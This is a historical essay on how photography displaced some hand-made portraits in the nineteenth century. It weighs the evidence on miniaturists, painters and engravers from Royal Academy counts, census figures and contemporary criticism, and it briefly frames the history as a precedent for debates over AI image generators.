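# Public demand or better technology: why photography displaced some hand-made pictures, and what that says about image generators

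## Pictures by hand and by camera, 1800 to 1900

Photography makes pictures by exposing a chemically sensitive surface to light. It became public in 1839, when Louis Daguerre in Paris and William Henry Fox Talbot in England announced two different processes within weeks of each other. Within a generation, photographers had taken over much of the trade in cheap portraits. The portrait miniature, a small hand-painted portrait made to be carried or given, declined sharply, while oil painting survived.

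An older medium is displaced when a newer one takes its sales, uses, jobs or standing. Photography displaced some hand-made pictures but not others, and writers on photography explain this in three ways. The demand explanation is that photography succeeded because the public already wanted a cheap and exact record of a face. The superiority explanation is that it succeeded because it did the job better, faster or more cheaply than a painter. The standing explanation is mainly about the hand-made pictures that were not displaced, and it is that painting's artistic prestige determined which ones people kept buying.

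Image generators are machine-learning systems that make pictures from written descriptions or other pictures. People who argue about how these systems affect human artists often cite photography as the precedent. How good a precedent it is depends partly on what the camera competed with.

### The trades before 1839

In 1830 a buyer could get a likeness (a picture valued for showing what a particular person looks like) at almost any price from a few pence to several hundred guineas.

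Oil portraits cost the most. By 1810 Thomas Lawrence, the leading portraitist in London, charged about 400 guineas for a full-length figure, more than a farm labourer earned in ten years. Painters in provincial towns charged a small fraction of that. Either way, the sitter posed several times, usually for an hour or more, then waited weeks or months for the canvas. Fashionable painters could grow rich. According to Orams and Simkin's *Portraiture in Sussex Before Photography*, Richard Buckner began with miniatures at the family house near Chichester, moved on to large portraits, and reportedly earned more than £6,000 a year by the early 1860s.

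Miniaturists also worked from life over several sittings, in watercolour on thin sheets of ivory. A provincial miniature might cost a few guineas and one by a fashionable London painter thirty or more. Families commissioned them when a son sailed for India, a relation emigrated or a daughter was about to marry. Orams and Simkin reproduce a pair from 1842 showing Rosetta Prendergast and William Fuller of Worthing, painted for their engagement. She died the next year at nineteen. The trade was large enough for the London miniaturist George Engleheart to paint some 4,900 miniatures. By the nineteenth century miniatures had also grown larger, and according to the Antiques Trade Gazette's *Miniature materials* many hung on a wall or stood on a piano. The Scottish painter Andrew Robertson worked on large rectangular plaques of ivory, which brought the miniature closer to oil painting in scale and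 technique, according to the Royal Collection Trust's *Queen Victoria (1819-1901)*.

A silhouette is a profile in solid black, painted or cut from paper. Silhouettes were for people who could not afford a miniature or did not want to wait for one. A practised cutter could make one with scissors in a few minutes, and charged from pence to a few shillings. Many cutters travelled. According to *Isabella Henderson Thomson*, a page by the dealer Wigs on the Green, the Frith family toured Britain in the 1830s and 1840s as the Royal Victoria Gallery, advertising themselves as "papyrotomists" to the Crown, and the two brothers later opened a photographic studio.

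Gilles-Louis Chrétien, a musician in the royal chapel at Versailles, invented a machine for drawing profiles, the physionotrace, between about 1783 and 1786. The operator followed the outline of the sitter's face with a pointer, and a set of jointed rods, like those of a pantograph, made a pencil draw the same line on paper. Jeffares's *Chrétien, Gilles-Louis*, an entry in a dictionary of pastellists, lists the price of a life-sized chalk drawing as 6 livres, several days' pay for a Paris labourer. For 15 livres the customer got twelve impressions of a small engraving made from the drawing, or a livre and a quarter apiece, and for 24 livres the engraved plate as well. Chrétien's partner Edme Quenedey drew the profiles and left the engraving to assistants. A Parisian of 1790 could therefore sit for a few minutes and later collect a dozen small portraits to give to friends, which is close to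 what photographic studios were selling seventy years later. However, the machine could only draw profiles, and each plate still needed an engraver.

Engravers lived mostly by copying other people's pictures. Bann (2001), in *Photographie et reproduction gravée*, uses the term "visual economy" for all the means of reproducing pictures available in a period, including their costs and how they reached buyers. France already had many such means by 1839. The most admired was line engraving, in which the engraver cuts the design into a copper plate with a burin, a sharp steel tool. It was so slow that the engraver Bervic spent seven years on a single plate and finished only twenty works in a career that ran from the old monarchy to the Restoration. A copper plate gave around 2,000 impressions before it wore out, and the steel plates introduced in the 1820s gave about 40,000. Lithography, in which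 the artist draws on stone with a greasy crayon, spread in France from 1816 and was much faster. Wood engraving was cheaper still, and it filled the illustrated magazines of the 1830s.

Reproducing a painting by hand could take months or decades. Paul Delaroche exhibited *The Execution of Lady Jane Grey* at the Paris Salon of 1834, and within about three months magazines had printed several wood engravings of it. Paul Mercuri began a burin engraving of the same picture the following year and took more than two decades to bring it to the public. Walter Benjamin, the German critic, later described a simple succession in which photography overtook lithography. Bann objects that wood engraving did more than lithography to spread cheap pictures, and that burin engraving was still a growing and profitable business in the 1850s, after photography had arrived.

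### The photographic processes

Draughtsmen had long traced scenes using the camera obscura, a dark box with a lens that projects an image of the view outside onto a screen. The difficulty was making the image permanent. Nicéphore Niépce, an inventor in Burgundy, worked on this in the 1820s. He got his best results by copying old engravings, so photography began at least as much as a way to reproduce prints as a way to record the world. After Niépce died in 1833, the work was continued by his partner, Daguerre, a painter and showman who ran the Diorama, a Paris theatre of enormous illusionistic pictures.

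**The daguerreotype (1839).** Daguerre polished a silver-plated copper sheet, made it light-sensitive with iodine vapour, exposed it in the camera and developed the image with heated mercury fumes. The first exposures took several minutes or more. Samuel Morse, the American painter and telegraph inventor, saw the results early in 1839. In a letter reprinted in Newhall's *Eighteen Thirty-Nine* (1990), he described a busy Paris boulevard that looked deserted except for one man who had stood still to have his boots brushed. The man's boots and legs were sharp, but his head and body were missing because they had moved. By about 1842, better lenses and more sensitive plates had cut exposures to well under a minute, and portrait studios had opened in New York, London and Paris.

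*Daguerre (1787–1851) and the Invention of Photography* describes each daguerreotype as a one-of-a-kind image. Anyone who wanted copies had to photograph the plate again or hire an engraver, and engravers copied early views of Athens and Egypt for a book published in 1842. The French state bought the process in exchange for pensions for Daguerre and Niépce's son, and the physicist François Arago disclosed it in Paris on 19 August 1839. Demand for the instructions was immediate. Newhall counts twenty-one editions of Daguerre's manual in six countries within four months.

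**The calotype (1841).** Talbot had made small negatives on sensitised paper since the 1830s, often by laying leaves or lace directly on the sheet, and showed some of these "photogenic drawings" in London on 25 January 1839. In his improved process, the calotype, a fairly short exposure, from under a minute in strong sun to several minutes, left an invisible image on the paper, which a chemical developer brought out as a negative. The photographer could then make as many positives as he liked by shining light through the negative onto other sheets. The paper's fibres softened the detail, and Talbot charged professionals for a licence, so in Britain the process appealed chiefly to well-off amateurs and travellers. A few studios did use it for portraits, including Hennah and Kent's Talbotype Portrait Gallery, which opened in a Brighton print-seller's premises where the miniaturist Charles Basebe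 often stayed.

In 1851 Frederick Scott Archer, an English sculptor, introduced the wet collodion process, which used glass negatives instead of paper ones. The photographer coated a glass plate with collodion, a syrup of guncotton dissolved in ether and alcohol, dipped it in a silver bath, and had to expose and develop it before it dried. Portrait exposures fell to a few seconds in good light. The negative was almost as sharp as a daguerreotype and could produce any number of paper prints. Archer did not patent the process, and most commercial studios used it until about 1880. Travelling photographers also used it, but they had to carry a darkroom with them.

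It also brought photographers into the engravers' business. The English photographer Robert Jefferson Bingham sold a collodion photograph of Delaroche's *Marie-Antoinette* in Britain in 1858 and 1859 for 12 shillings, when an engraving of the painting, published the year before, cost 40. Bann points out that Bingham had photographed the engraving rather than the painting.

**The carte de visite (1854).** André Disdéri, a Paris photographer, patented a way to put several small portraits, usually eight, on one glass plate, using a camera with several lenses or a sliding plate-holder. An assistant printed the whole plate at once, cut up the sheet and pasted the pieces on cards about the size of a visiting card. The new format still used collodion chemistry, and exposures still took seconds. From around 1860, customers of modest means ordered the cards by the dozen, exchanged them and collected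 them in albums, along with shop-bought cards of royalty and actors.

**The gelatin dry plate (1871).** Richard Leach Maddox, an English doctor, suspended the silver salts in gelatin, which stayed sensitive to light after it dried. By the late 1870s factories were selling plates that photographers could store for months and develop later. Improved emulsions needed only a fraction of a second's exposure in daylight, so photographers no longer needed a tripod. They still made copies from the negative. The plates suited professionals and made photography practical for amateurs who did not want to mix chemicals.

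**The Kodak (1888) and the Brownie (1900).** George Eastman, a plate manufacturer in Rochester, New York, sold the first Kodak for $25. The small box camera came loaded with a roll of film for 100 pictures, each taken in a fraction of a second. When the roll was full, the owner posted the whole camera to the factory and paid $10 for the prints and a new roll. The Brownie cut the price of a camera to one dollar, with film at 15 cents, and Eastman's company advertised it to children. Before these cameras, most people who wanted a photographic portrait had gone to a photographer, but now a family member could take it.

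### "From today, painting is dead"

Histories of photography often begin with the story that Delaroche, the painter of *Lady Jane Grey*, exclaimed on first seeing a daguerreotype that from that day painting was dead. Newhall reports finding the remark in practically every history of the subject, but the evidence that Delaroche said it is poor.

The earliest known source for Delaroche's remark that painting was dead is Gaston Tissandier's *Les merveilles de la photographie*, a popular science book published in 1874, thirty-five years after the event and eighteen after Delaroche's death. Tissandier was born in 1843, so he cannot have heard the words himself. In his telling, Delaroche snatches a plate from Daguerre's hands and shows it to everyone, crying "La peinture est morte à dater de ce jour!" ("Painting is dead from this day on!"). The historian Helmut Gernsheim repeated the story in English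 in 1955 and added that Delaroche had said it "hysterically". A year later, Gernsheim named Tissandier as the first source and doubted that Delaroche had spoken the words in August 1839, but the 1982 edition of his history still included the scene and set it in August.

Records from 1839 suggest instead that Delaroche welcomed photography. Bann, who has also written a book on Delaroche, thinks the painter first saw daguerreotypes in the last months of 1838, well before the public disclosure at which the story places him. On 7 January 1839 the physicist Jean-Baptiste Biot told the Académie des sciences that he had viewed Daguerre's pictures with Delaroche. A newspaper reported that week that the painter shared the academicians' admiration and expected artists to learn from the plates how light falls. Arago then asked Delaroche for a written opinion to support the pension bill, and Delaroche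 called the discovery "an immense service rendered to art" in his reply. He kept painting until his death in 1856, as Photo Museum Ireland's *From today, painting is dead* notes, and several pupils from his studio became leading photographers.

In the same note to Arago, Delaroche wrote that engravers had nothing to fear from the daguerreotype, because they would make copies of its images. Arago cut the passage from his speech. The prediction was reasonable for a process that could not produce copies itself, but paper and glass negatives overtook the daguerreotype, and burin engraving eventually disappeared.

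None of this proves that Delaroche never said it. In *Mostantól a festészet halott*, a Hungarian essay that takes the remark as its title, Farkas argues that a missing source is not a refutation and that the idea was probably circulating at the time. Even Bann allows that the supposed exclamation had some real force behind it, and that Delaroche may have meant his public praise to soften effects he could foresee. But plausibility is not enough to establish a quotation. By the 1870s the idea was common enough for Flaubert to mock it in his *Dictionary of Accepted Ideas*, so Tissandier could easily have attached it to a famous name.

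The fear that photography would supersede art is well documented and predates the public disclosure of Daguerre's method. On 2 February 1839 The Spectator, a London weekly, wrote that the invention "looks like superseding Art altogether", since no painter could match nature for accuracy or speed. The writer then reassured painters that their work would be "as much in request as ever, but in a higher field", where taste and invention counted for more.

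## How far photography displaced painters and miniaturists

Histories of photography often cite the portrait miniature as the clearest case of a hand-made picture that photography destroyed. Menick, in an essay comparing photography with generative AI, reports this view but questions it, because the records are sparse and some are evidence against it. The question is also hard to settle because "displaced" can mean several kinds of loss, and a medium can undergo one without the others.

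### Four kinds of loss

A medium loses sales when people buy fewer of its products. It loses a use when people still want something done, such as sending a portrait to a fiancé, but do it another way. An occupation shrinks when fewer people can earn a living from it. Artistic standing is the regard of critics, academies and collectors. A medium can lose it while still selling well, or keep it after sales have collapsed.

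Painters' account books would be the best evidence of miniature sales, but few survive. Censuses and trade directories list the occupations people gave for themselves, but not what they earned. Exhibition catalogues and reviews are mainly evidence of painters' standing, and historians who cite them as evidence of sales assume that standing and sales rose and fell together.

Photography took over most of the miniature's uses. Lester notes in *The Renaissance of Miniature Painting* that people had treated miniatures much as they now treat photographs. Some royal suitors studied a miniature of the proposed bride before negotiations went further. After 1839 people still exchanged small portraits at engagements and partings, but more and more of these were photographs. Daguerreotypists sold their plates in small hinged cases like those used for miniatures.

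Photography was slower to take over other uses. In *Grafiek naar vroege foto's, 1839-1870*, a Dutch study of prints made after early photographs, Hans Rooseboom warns against assuming that photography soon captured the market for documentary pictures. Printmakers kept producing large numbers of engravings and lithographs of faces, towns and public events after 1839. Photographs were accurate enough for such work, but printers could not reproduce them in ink on a press.

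### Old customers and new ones

A miniaturist loses a sale to photography, which is called substitution, only if the photograph's buyer would otherwise have paid for a miniature. If the buyer would otherwise have gone without a portrait, the sale is market expansion and the miniaturist loses nothing.

Photography could have ruined the miniaturists while selling almost entirely to people who had never bought a miniature. Suppose that in some year, without photography, people would have bought 10,000 miniatures. Instead, 9,000 of those purchases go to photographers, who sell a million pictures in all. The miniaturists have lost nine-tenths of their trade, yet fewer than one photograph in a hundred replaced a miniature.

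Photographers could make far more portraits a year than miniaturists, judging by the surviving figures. Henry Pollock, a photographer in Baltimore, said he made 5,500 likenesses a year. Few miniaturists would have finished more than 100, according to *miniatures and photograph* (2007), a collector's article. That estimate is about right for George Engleheart, who painted 4,900 miniatures in about forty years. Pollock had a business reason to exaggerate and probably had assistants, but even a fifth of his figure would be eleven times a busy miniaturist's output.

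A rough calculation for Britain gives an upper limit on the share of photographs that replaced miniatures. The 1841 census listed 4,337 artists in the fine arts. If each had painted only miniatures and finished 100 a year, they would have made about 434,000 a year. The historian Aaron Scharf, whom Menick cites, estimates that 105 million photographs were made in Great Britain by 1862. Even if photographs had replaced all of those hypothetical miniatures, the replacements would account for only about 0.4 per cent of that total. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because a single sitting could produce a dozen prints and shops sold portraits of celebrities by the thousand. However, even a hundredth of Scharf's estimate would be more than twice the hypothetical output of miniatures.

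The ceiling leaves out silhouettes, and the 1841 list of occupations has no heading for silhouettists. Silhouettes were so quick and cheap to make that silhouettists may have produced far more portraits than miniaturists, and their customers were the people most likely to want a cheap photograph. Some of the apparent growth in the market was probably photographs replacing silhouettes.

A large expansion also does not mean that miniaturists kept their customers. Ten studios working at Pollock's rate would have made 55,000 likenesses a year, the same number as 550 miniaturists. Even the small English photography trade of the 1840s could have served a large share of the people who had bought miniatures.

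In August 1846 the Spectator's *Photographic Miniatures* compared the daguerreotype with the bad cheap portrait, which took up the sitter's time and ended in a "vulgar caricature". A photographer could make an exact picture in half a minute for the same price, so photography was "preferable under ordinary circumstances". The critic thought it would never supersede the best portrait painting, because a gifted painter could convey intellect and animation as well as features.

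The critic also thought that photography suited young sitters with fair, smooth skin but made old, anxious or weather-beaten ones look grim, because the plate exaggerated every line and turned ruddy skin black. Wealthy elderly sitters therefore had a reason besides prestige to stay with a painter. Colouring the plate by hand reduced the problem, and the critic compared the result to a low-toned miniature on ivory. Menick argues that a monochrome plate and a coloured painting were never interchangeable, so taste would have had to change radically for one to replace the other. But hand-colouring had narrowed the gap by 1846, and buyers can choose the cheaper of two products even when they differ.

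### Miniatures at the Royal Academy

The Royal Academy's annual exhibition in London included more than 300 miniatures in 1830 and 33 in 1870. This fall of about nine-tenths is the statistic writers most often use to show photography's effect on miniature painting.

In *The English Miniature*, a review of a scholarly history of the subject, Quennell (1982) reports over 200 miniatures by some thirty artists at the Academy's seventieth exhibition, which opened in 1838, the year before photography became public. On these figures, the number of miniatures had already fallen by about a third in the eight years since 1830. If it had kept falling by a third every eight years, it would have reached about 40 by 1870 even without photography, which is close to the actual 33.

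However, both early figures are rounded. If the Academy showed 300 miniatures in 1830 and 240 in 1838, the number fell by only a fifth in the eight years before photography. At that rate, it would still have shown about 98 in 1870, three times the actual number. The Academy also moved to new rooms in Trafalgar Square in 1837, which could have changed how many small works it accepted. The counts are therefore consistent with photography having caused most of the decline after 1838, but also with it having made little difference to a decline already under way.

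Historians also disagree about the timing. Quennell writes that the miniature began to lose its popular appeal only in the 1860s. Lester writes that miniatures were already rare at the Academy by the late 1850s, and that the speed of the decline surprised many people. Miniatures may have stayed popular with private buyers for some years after painters stopped sending them to the Academy, but neither writer gives counts for the 1850s that would settle the question.

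The exhibition counts are also a poor guide to sales. A committee chose the works, and most exhibitors were ambitious painters with London reputations. A provincial miniaturist who charged two guineas could have lost every customer without changing the Academy's total. At the top of the trade, Queen Victoria continually employed Sir William Ross, and the Royal Collection has more than fifty of his miniatures, according to Remington. In 1851, ten years after photographic studios opened in London, reviewers were rapturous about his portrait of the Princess Royal in Turkish costume. Robert Thorburn, who painted the largest known miniatures on ivory, also received several royal commissions in the 1840s.

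Thorburn's large format may have contributed to the decline of miniature painting. Reviewing an exhibition of old miniatures in April 1889, The Spectator blamed the "large miniatures" of recent times for helping to bring down the art. The critic was writing decades later and preferred the older, smaller kind. Still, owners could not carry around a miniature that had to hang on a wall, so it lost one of its advantages over oil painting.

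### What the miniaturists did next

Miniaturists who lost commissions did not necessarily lose their livelihoods. According to Menick's summary, Scharf names several who had taken up photography by 1841. Others switched to different kinds of painting, worked for studios colouring photographs, or sold photographic portraits they had finished in watercolour or crayon.

Henry Collen was one of the first miniaturists to take up photography. He had taught drawing to the future Queen Victoria and painted miniatures of the royal family. In 1841 he took a licence from Talbot and opened a London studio for calotype portraits. He strengthened the faces by hand to make up for the calotype's soft detail, and some of his portraits are nearly as much painting as photograph. He gave up the studio within a few years and went back to painting.

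Henry Colton Shumway, one of New York's leading miniaturists in the 1830s, turned to colouring photographs as commissions dwindled. Lester writes that many British miniaturists had to do the same for a living. The work used their existing skills. The colourist tinted a finished daguerreotype with subdued purples and browns for the clothes, blue for the background, and enough warmth in the lips and cheeks to stop them looking livid. An artist named Mansion coloured daguerreotypes for Antoine Claudet's London studio and worked up its paper portraits in sepia. The Spectator describes him stippling the paper portraits, building up tone from tiny dots as miniaturists did on ivory.

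Colouring also makes it hard to count sales of miniatures and photographs separately. *miniatures and photograph* includes a portrait of a lady that looks like a painted miniature except in two corners, where the photograph shows through the watercolour. A customer might have ordered such a picture as a cheap miniature or as an expensive photograph. The colourist was paid either way, but usually worked in someone else's studio and did not sign the picture.

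According to Brave Fine Art's *Heath, Henry Charles (1829-1898)*, an entry in a dealer's directory, Henry Charles Heath took up miniature painting after his father died in 1848 and gained a good reputation. When photography began to reduce his opportunities, he became a professional photographer and worked as one for many years. He returned to miniatures in 1872 and gained commissions from the Queen. The Royal Academy's *RA Collection* records that he became her official miniature painter in October 1890, and dates his exhibiting career from 1851 to 1898. Photography clearly took work from Heath in middle life, although the beginning and end of his career show only a successful miniaturist.

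The trade also passed partly from men to women. By the end of the century, according to The Johnston Collection's *Miniature Portraits*, "photographer" had replaced "miniature painter" as the main trade in personal portraits. Most photographers were men, while women coloured and finished the pictures in back rooms. Women had also largely replaced men in painting the miniatures that people still ordered. Thames & Hudson's blurb for a Royal Collection catalogue says the number of miniaturists dwindled "almost to nothing" by the end of Victoria's reign. That must be an exaggeration, because a society of miniature painters formed in London in 1896 and the art revived.

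### Counting artists and photographers

Censuses cover everyone who reported an occupation, including artists who never exhibited. Ditto Books' *Occupations of persons enumerated in Great Britain in the year 1841*, a transcription of the official summary, lists 4,337 people under "Artist (Fine Arts)". For 1861, Ditto Books' *Alphabetical and classified arrangement of the occupations of the males and females* lists 5,490 people in England and Wales under "Artist, Painter". The number of artists therefore rose in photography's first two decades, even though the 1861 figure leaves out Scotland.

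The population grew too, so the useful comparison is per head. Ideally it would use the number of artists in England and Wales alone in 1841. The published total of 4,337 covers all of Great Britain, so it is an upper limit for England and Wales.

| Area and year | Artists | Population | Artists per million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great Britain, 1841 | 4,337 | 18.53 million | 234 |
| England and Wales, 1841 (upper limit) | 4,337 | 15.91 million | 273 |
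| England and Wales, 1861 | 5,490 | 20.07 million | 274 |

Scotland had artists, so the true figure for England and Wales in 1841 was below 273 per million. In 1861 it was 274, so artists, as the census categorized them, became more common relative to the population.

Part of that increase may come from better recording. The number of women rose from 299 to 853, accounting for nearly half of the total increase. In 1841 enumerators did not have to record the occupations of wives, or of sons and daughters who helped their parents without wages, so some of the additional women in 1861 were probably already painting twenty years earlier.

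The result for men is less certain. There were 4,038 male artists in Great Britain in 1841 and 4,637 in England and Wales in 1861. The 1861 figure is 231 per million people. If all the male artists counted in 1841 had lived in England and Wales, the rate there would have been 254, so it fell by at most about 9 per cent. It fell only if fewer than about 9 per cent of Britain's male artists lived in Scotland in 1841. That is possible because artists gathered in London, although Scotland had 14 per cent of the population.

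The number of artists rose, but it might have risen faster without photography. Between the same two lists, sculptors doubled from 306 to 614, architects increased from 1,675 to 3,843, and actors from 1,563 to 2,202. If the number of painters had grown as fast as the number of sculptors, there would have been about 8,700 painters in 1861, some 3,200 more than the census found. If it had grown only as fast as the number of actors, the shortfall would be about 600. It is a guess which of these comparisons is right, if either is. Architects had a building boom, and the census office reorganised its headings between the two dates.

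Photographers appear in the British occupation tables only after 1841. There were 51 in 1851, while patents still restricted the English trade. By 1861 England and Wales had 2,534 "photographic artists" and assistants, nearly one for every two painters. Together the two groups numbered 400 per million people, compared with 234 artists per million in Great Britain in 1841. Picture-making had become a much larger occupation, and most of the growth was in photography.

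The United States census of 1860 counted 3,154 photographers, about 100 per million people. England and Wales had 126 per million a year later, but that figure explicitly includes assistants, so the real difference may have been small. Neither count separates former painters and miniaturists from people who came to photography from other work, such as farming.

The census's main weakness as evidence about miniaturists is that "artist" covers every kind of painter. If 500 miniaturists had given up and 500 landscape painters had started work, the total would not have changed. A miniaturist who lived by teaching drawing could still report being an artist. So could a colourist in a photographer's studio, although some colourists may have been counted under photography and others among the 344 "print and map colourers" of 1861. Heath could truthfully have reported either of his trades.

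A breakdown by age might reveal a trade's decline sooner, because young people stop entering it before older ones leave. Vision of Britain's *1841 Census of Great Britain, Occupations* gives ages, and 255 of the 4,337 artists it counts were under twenty. The 1861 summary list does not give ages. The craze for cartes de visite had begun only about a year before the census of April 1861, so any harm it did to painters would appear in later returns.

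The census evidence is strongest against the claim that photography had put painters in general out of work by 1861. Miniaturists were a minority of painters, so the evidence cannot rule out heavy losses among them.

### The miniature's standing

Old miniatures were still admired as art while living painters struggled to sell new ones. In 1863 the South Kensington Museum, now the Victoria and Albert, put on a large exhibition of miniatures. Its director hoped their beauty would help revive the art, but Lester notes that it did not. Collectors were still lending fine examples to an exhibition that The Spectator reviewed in 1889.

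Two articles from the 1910s described a decline in new miniatures. *The Beauchamp Miniatures at the Victoria and Albert Museum* (1917) complained that miniaturists had descended from reading character to "titivation" and had lost their pride in the art, because leading artists had left lesser ones to make small copies of their pictures. *Modern Miniatures* (1918) called the miniature "largely subservient to photography" and blamed the camera's influence for its decline.

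These are the opinions of two reviewers with strong tastes, published long after the trade had shrunk. They do suggest how losing sales could lower the art's standing. A painter who could no longer get sitters might colour photographs or copy them onto ivory, which gave critics less reason to regard miniature painting as an independent art. But miniaturists had copied oil paintings well before 1839, so photography cannot be the only reason that critics associated miniatures with copying.

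### Rooseboom's objection

Rooseboom made the fullest case against the usual story that photography displaced painters and miniaturists in "Myths and misconceptions", a 2006 article on nineteenth-century painting and photography. According to Menick, the Dutch artists Rooseboom studied hardly suffered from photography and may even have benefited from it. Rooseboom found only one painter whom it had demonstrably harmed. He also found that miniature painting in the Netherlands was declining before photography existed, and concluded that "any decline set in before photography was invented and became established".

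The early decline is his best evidence. If Dutch buyers were already losing interest in miniatures in the 1820s and 1830s, a simple comparison of the trade before and after 1839 will overstate the losses photography caused. The Academy's figures for 1830 and 1838 raise the same possibility for England. However, photography could still have taken the remaining customers from a trade that was already shrinking slowly. To separate the two causes, a historian would need regular figures from before and after photographers opened their studios, to see whether the rate of decline changed.

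Rooseboom acknowledges that there are "barely any hard figures at all" on how many portrait painters there were or what they earned, so it is difficult to know what to conclude from finding a single victim. If photography ruined a hundred Dutch painters, and each had a one in a hundred chance of leaving a complaint that survives, a historian would expect to find about one case. The historian would also find one case if photography had ruined only one painter and that painter was certain to leave a record.

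The lack of recorded complaints about photographers would be stronger evidence that few Dutch painters were displaced if they had left many letters and accounts from the 1840s and 1850s that described other troubles. It is weaker evidence if most of the painters at risk were obscure, since portraitists who charged little faced the most competition and were the least likely to have biographers. Painters who changed trades are also hard to identify as displaced, because someone who became a photographer at thirty usually appears in the records as a photographer.

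Contemporary complaints also have weaknesses. The English miniaturist Alfred Tidey recalled showing a miniature called *Boy with White Mice* to Samuel Rogers, the elderly banker and poet, in about 1845. In the passage Quennell quotes, Rogers said it was better than Murillo and urged Tidey to continue in that style. Tidey did not dare tell him that many people had admired the picture but nobody had offered to buy it. Tidey wrote that photography was then threatening to "annihilate Miniature Painting as an art".

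Tidey knew the trade, so his fear is good evidence that some miniaturists felt threatened within a few years of the first studios opening. The unsold picture is weaker evidence of photography's effect, because it was a scene from everyday life and the studios of 1845 were selling portraits. A buyer who passed over a painting of a boy with mice probably didn't have a daguerreotype taken instead. The critic of 1846 was making a prediction and a recommendation, and did not report any sales.

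The British evidence conflicts less with Rooseboom's conclusion than it seems to, because the best of that evidence is about one product, the miniature, while Rooseboom's broader argument is about whether painters suffered. A portraitist who switched from miniatures to larger oil commissions and earned as much as before would contribute to the miniature's decline, but photography would not have harmed that painter.

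## The explanation from public demand

Photographers sold far more portraits than miniaturists could have painted, so most of the photographers' customers had probably never bought a miniature. According to the demand explanation, many of these people had wanted a portrait for years and bought one as soon as good ones became cheap.

### What counts as demand

In economics, the demand for a product is how much of it people would buy at a given price. Suppose a town has 1,000 households. Six hundred would pay a shilling for a recognisable likeness of someone in the family, and 20 of those would pay as much as two guineas. While the local miniaturist charges two guineas, only 20 households buy. When a photographer arrives and charges a shilling, 600 do, although nobody wants a likeness any more than before. The additional 580 households had latent demand, a want that leads to purchases only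 once people can afford a product that satisfies it.

Suppose the photographer starts a fashion for albums, and the number of households willing to pay a shilling rises to 800. The extra 200 are new demand. A historian who has only the photographer's sales cannot tell these 200 from the 580, because in both cases more people bought portraits.

Wanting a likeness is also different from wanting a photograph. A mother whose son is emigrating wants to remember his face, and a miniature, a silhouette or a photograph would all help. Before 1839 hardly anyone except the few experimenters trying to make a photograph could have wanted one. The demand explanation is therefore about likenesses. Silhouettes already sold for pence, so it is specifically about exact pictures of the whole face, which most people could not get cheaply.

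The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Before 1839, many people wanted likenesses that were both cheap and exact.
2. Photography spread first and fastest where it supplied them.
3. It did not need acceptance as art to do so.
4. The want for cheap, exact likenesses therefore explains photography's success.

### The market before photography

Much of the evidence for the first premise comes from Gisèle Freund, a German-born photographer and sociologist. She wrote the first doctoral study of photography's history in 1936, according to Transatlantic Cultures' *Gisèle Freund the life of a story teller with camera retold*. The Charnel-House's *The golden age of bourgeois portraiture before the rise of photography* (2015) reprints a chapter from her book *Photography and Society* (1970) on the forerunners of the photographic portrait.

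Freund argues that the French middle classes began around 1750 to buy portraits, which had long been a privilege of the aristocracy. A portrait confirmed to the sitter, and everyone else who saw it, that he had risen in society. These customers had less to spend than nobles, so portraitists looked for faster methods. They sold miniatures at moderate prices, then silhouettes, then profiles made with the physionotrace, a tracing machine that Chrétien invented in the 1780s. Freund treats the photograph as the last stage of this mechanisation.

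The physionotrace operators advertised in the Paris newspapers in 1788. A small portrait cost three francs, but the customer had to order at least two and pay half in advance. For six francs the operator added the sitter's hair and costume, and the pose took only a minute. A coloured profile cost twelve francs and took three minutes. The Paris Salon of 1793 included 100 physionotrace portraits, and three years later they filled twelve rooms, with fifty in each.

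These sales took place half a century before photography, so they are good evidence that Parisians wanted quick portraits, but weaker evidence about everyone else. Freund thinks that nobody practised the physionotrace in the provinces and that it may not have interested most of the middle class, let alone the poor. Its popularity also ended around 1830, nearly a decade before Daguerre's announcement. If demand for cheap portraits was steady or growing, something other than photography, possibly lithographed portraits, must have taken the operators' customers.

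It is less clear that people wanted exactness. Freund quotes an art historian's remark that French portraitists before the Revolution idealised every face, even a shopkeeper's, until it resembled a prince's. Customers were presumably happy to pay for this, so the middle class of 1780 seems to have wanted flattery at least as much as accuracy. Photographers could not easily supply flattery.

### Portraits for a shilling

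In her 1857 essay *Photography*, Elizabeth Eastlake, an English art critic whose husband was the first chairman of the Photographic Society in London, used the London trade directory to show how fast the business had grown. The directory listed one daguerreotypist in 1842, Richard Beard, who had four establishments by 1843. There were no more than seven photographers in 1852, but 66 in 1855 and 147 in 1857.

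The directory's early entries were incomplete. Henry Collen had opened his calotype studio in 1841 and Antoine Claudet was in business by 1846, though Eastlake concluded that Beard alone supplied London until 1847. The directory also left out the cheapest photographers, who set out trays of specimens along the main streets. According to Eastlake, they made portraits of "our lowest servants" for a shilling, perhaps one or two days' wages for a housemaid. She wrote that a Rothschild bride could not have bought such a picture at any price twenty years earlier. Photographers with travelling vans visited villages too small to support a studio.

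Freund gives figures for Marseille from a paper read to the city's statistical society in 1868. By 1850 the city had four or five miniaturists, and only two were well enough known to paint fifty portraits a year. Within a few years it had nearly fifty photographers, who made an average of 1,200 pictures each a year and sold them for 15 francs apiece. That is about 60,000 photographs a year, compared with at most 250 miniatures. A photograph cost about a tenth as much as a painted portrait, but 15 francs was still roughly a week's pay for a labourer. Most of the customers were probably middle-class, unlike the servants who bought shilling portraits in London.

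None of this shows that photographers did better with portraits than with other subjects. Comparing studios with photographers who had no customers helps to show that. Amateurs formed the world's first photography club, the Edinburgh Calotype Club, in the early 1840s. Purple Motes' *rapid rise of commercial photography* reports that a search for "portrait" in the catalogue of the club's two surviving albums returned 89 of 332 prints. Roughly 70 per cent of the pictures therefore showed something else, and searches for "castle" and "church" returned 33 and 35. Commercial studios, by contrast, "almost surely" made little besides portraits.

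The comparison is rough because the albums contain 70 duplicate prints, a keyword search can miss portraits that a cataloguer described in other words, and there is no matching count for the studios. Most studios also used the daguerreotype, which recorded faces more sharply than the calotype. But the process cannot fully explain the difference, because David Octavius Hill and Robert Adamson made calotype portraits professionally in Edinburgh in the same decade, and Eastlake still thought them the most picturesque photographs anyone had produced. Studios also had to make pictures people would pay for, whereas the amateurs photographed castles because they liked them.

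Eastlake's view of what photographs did well supports this point. She thought the camera was best at rough, broken surfaces such as quarried stone, rusted armour and carved buildings. A clean young face was, in her view, among the hardest subjects. Blue eyes came out colourless, golden hair looked dyed, and the point of light in the eye grew so large that it looked like a cataract. If photographers had simply sold what their equipment did best, the trays on London's streets would have been filled with pictures of buildings rather than portraits.

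However, the number of studios exaggerates how much the public preferred portraits. One good negative of York Minster could supply prints to everyone who wanted a view of it, but every sitter needed a separate exposure, and usually a studio nearby. Portraiture would have employed more photographers than architecture even if the public had cared equally about both.

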